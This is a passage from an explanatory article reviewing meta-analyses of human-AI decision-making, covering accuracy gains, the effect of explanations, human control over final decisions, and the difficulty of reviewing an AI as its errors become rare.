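Yes-or-no decisions did particularly badly, at −0.53, while choices among several categories averaged 0.11, which is not significantly different from zero. This is surprising, because someone who spots a wrong label in a yes-or-no task knows the right one. The yes-or-no tasks may have included more things that people judge poorly, such as whether a review is fake.

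### Who is better alone

The results depended heavily on which party was more accurate to begin with.

| Better alone | Effects | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

When people outperform the AI, the two comparisons are the same. The figures in the second row differ only because they come from different statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these effects separately, both were 0.39.

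"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. It cites an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

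Under the simple model of handing over decisions, people could have reached 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews by copying the AI on 78% of them. Copying can't explain the result for birds because the AI was less accurate than the people, so they must have chosen well when to follow it.

Who makes the final decision may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems, it was the person. Overruling the AI too often does little harm when the person is better at the task than the AI, but a lot of harm when the person is worse.

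### Explanations and confidence in the first analysis

Neither explanations nor confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

| Information from the AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better party |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| With confidence | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Without confidence | 0.66 | −0.29 |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give these features less attention. That may go too far, because they recorded only whether there was an explanation. They counted a highlighted path through a maze, which people can check, the same as a heatmap that people can't check. If only the first kind helps, the average might not show that benefit.

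The table also compares different experiments with one another. A fairer test compares people who saw the AI's answer with people who saw the same answer and an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found 11 such comparisons. Explanations added 0.07, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.30. In 33 other comparisons, people who had AI help with explanations did better than people who had no help, by 0.59. So most of the benefit probably came from the AI's answer. The analysis covered only nine papers and counted confidence as a kind of explanation.

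### The update on generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They excluded simple classifiers like the one for hotel reviews. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35).

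The second figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

The margins of error for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and the experiments covered different tasks, so the drop doesn't show that people now work less well with AI. In the first analysis, the average effect of combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. The update gives little support to that hopeful trend.

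In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. This can happen when journals publish successes more readily than failures, so the estimated gains of 0.64 and 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The comparisons with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, showed no significant sign of this pattern.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. In what they describe as a sanity check, Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI, from a different company, check 30 papers at each of three stages. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but with a sample that small, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues want larger audits,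 including of how the agents coded features such as explanations.

### Why explanations went with larger gains

In the update, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Experiments that divided the work between people and AI, for instance by giving them different subtasks, showed better results relative to people alone (p = 0.005) and relative to whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031).

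Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. A standard correction for just two tests would make the last result non-significant. The result about explanations would remain significant after a correction for about two dozen tests, so chance is a smaller concern for that result than the other differences between the experiments.

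Experiments with explanations may have used stronger models or different tasks. The AI's lead over people was wider in decision tasks than in creative ones. If explanations were also more common in decision tasks, they would be associated with larger gains even if they had no effect.

In the simple model, the gain over people alone can easily grow without anyone judging better, because it equals the share of decisions people hand over times the AI's lead in accuracy. If people are right 60% of the time and hand over half their decisions, they gain 10 percentage points from an AI that is 80% accurate and 15 from one that is 90% accurate. If an explanation persuaded them to hand over 70% of decisions to the weaker AI, their gain would rise from 10 to 14 points.

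Following a stronger AI more often should also bring people closer to its accuracy. The update reports no link between explanations and how much a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone, but 171 effects may be too few to detect one. The result for explanations could therefore reflect better judgement, more copying of the AI or stronger AIs.

The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI, and they give this approach some support. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients. The AI's assessments were then 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the images on which it estimated it would be more accurate than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for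 people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own.

People were not in charge in either of the two successes. The therapists supplied information for a decision that the AI made, and in the image experiment the AI chose which cases people saw.

### Control and wrong advice

Neither meta-analysis recorded human agency or separated cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The closest feature to agency they recorded was whether an experiment divided the work between the person and the AI, but this doesn't show how much the person's own judgement determined the result.

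This matters because very different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people alone are right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task. Two groups receive different explanations:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right labels | 80% | 70% |
| Accepts wrong labels | 70% | 30% |
| Follow rate | 78% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The first group's results are what we would expect if people copied half the AI's labels at random. The second group follows the AI much less and catches 70% of its errors. Both groups are 10 points more accurate than people alone and 10 points less accurate than the AI, so they would look equally successful in a meta-analysis of accuracy.

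The pooled results therefore can't show whether explanations let people gain accuracy without giving up control. Turchi and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a system preserves people's autonomy as well as whether it improves accuracy. For yes-or-no tasks, a future meta-analysis could start by collecting the follow rates needed for the test described earlier.

### Human input as AI becomes more accurate

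A more accurate AI can make people's results look better while reducing what people contribute. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and were right 61.2% of the time. They then saw the response of one of two older language models and answered again.

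| Model | Model alone | Worker with model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |

Workers with the weaker model were about as accurate as that model alone. Those with the stronger model, GPT-4o, were more accurate, but significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and was 87.7% accurate, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

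With the weaker model, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers, unlike the rule, could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

People also contribute less when they rely on the same evidence as the AI. If both recognise a textbook formula, for example, a person who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time and already has half of the AI's evidence. In Kong and colleagues' mathematical model, if this person fully trusts the AI but ignores the overlap, the pair becomes less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is right about 82% of the time. A perfectly rational person using the AI would never do worse than the AI alone. In the experiment, the overlap was small, and the workers' main error was giving the AI's evidence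 only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

A person who reviews an AI's yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. This gets harder as the AI makes fewer errors. The table shows the largest share of right answers they can reject without lowering accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Limit if the person catches half the errors | Limit if they catch a tenth |
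|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 130 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The last column matters because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Xu and colleagues found that many of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong were also difficult for people. On the questions where it was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that was not significant. The researchers left one set of factual questions out of their attempts to combine answers because the AI was already 98.3% accurate on it.

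People may also check less carefully when errors are rare. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that a more reliable AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each error they catch could earn at most 13 bonuses per hundred cases if the AI is 87% accurate, but only one if it is 99% accurate.

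A reviewer of the 2024 meta-analysis argues in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people remain in high-stakes decisions to prevent rare but serious errors. Average accuracy doesn't show whether they do. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in a thousand cases, and one of them does a hundred times as much harm as any other error. A person who catches that one but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.1%, yet reduces the total harm by almost three-quarters. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how much harm different errors do. The argument works only if people catch the serious errors, which neither meta-analysis tested.

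Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes the better judge. An AI may have weaknesses that another AI learns to exploit, and a combination of people and AI may be harder to fool. People are also right by definition about what they themselves prefer. If AI comes to rate all chatbot answers, people could still write the rules it applies and judge samples of its work.
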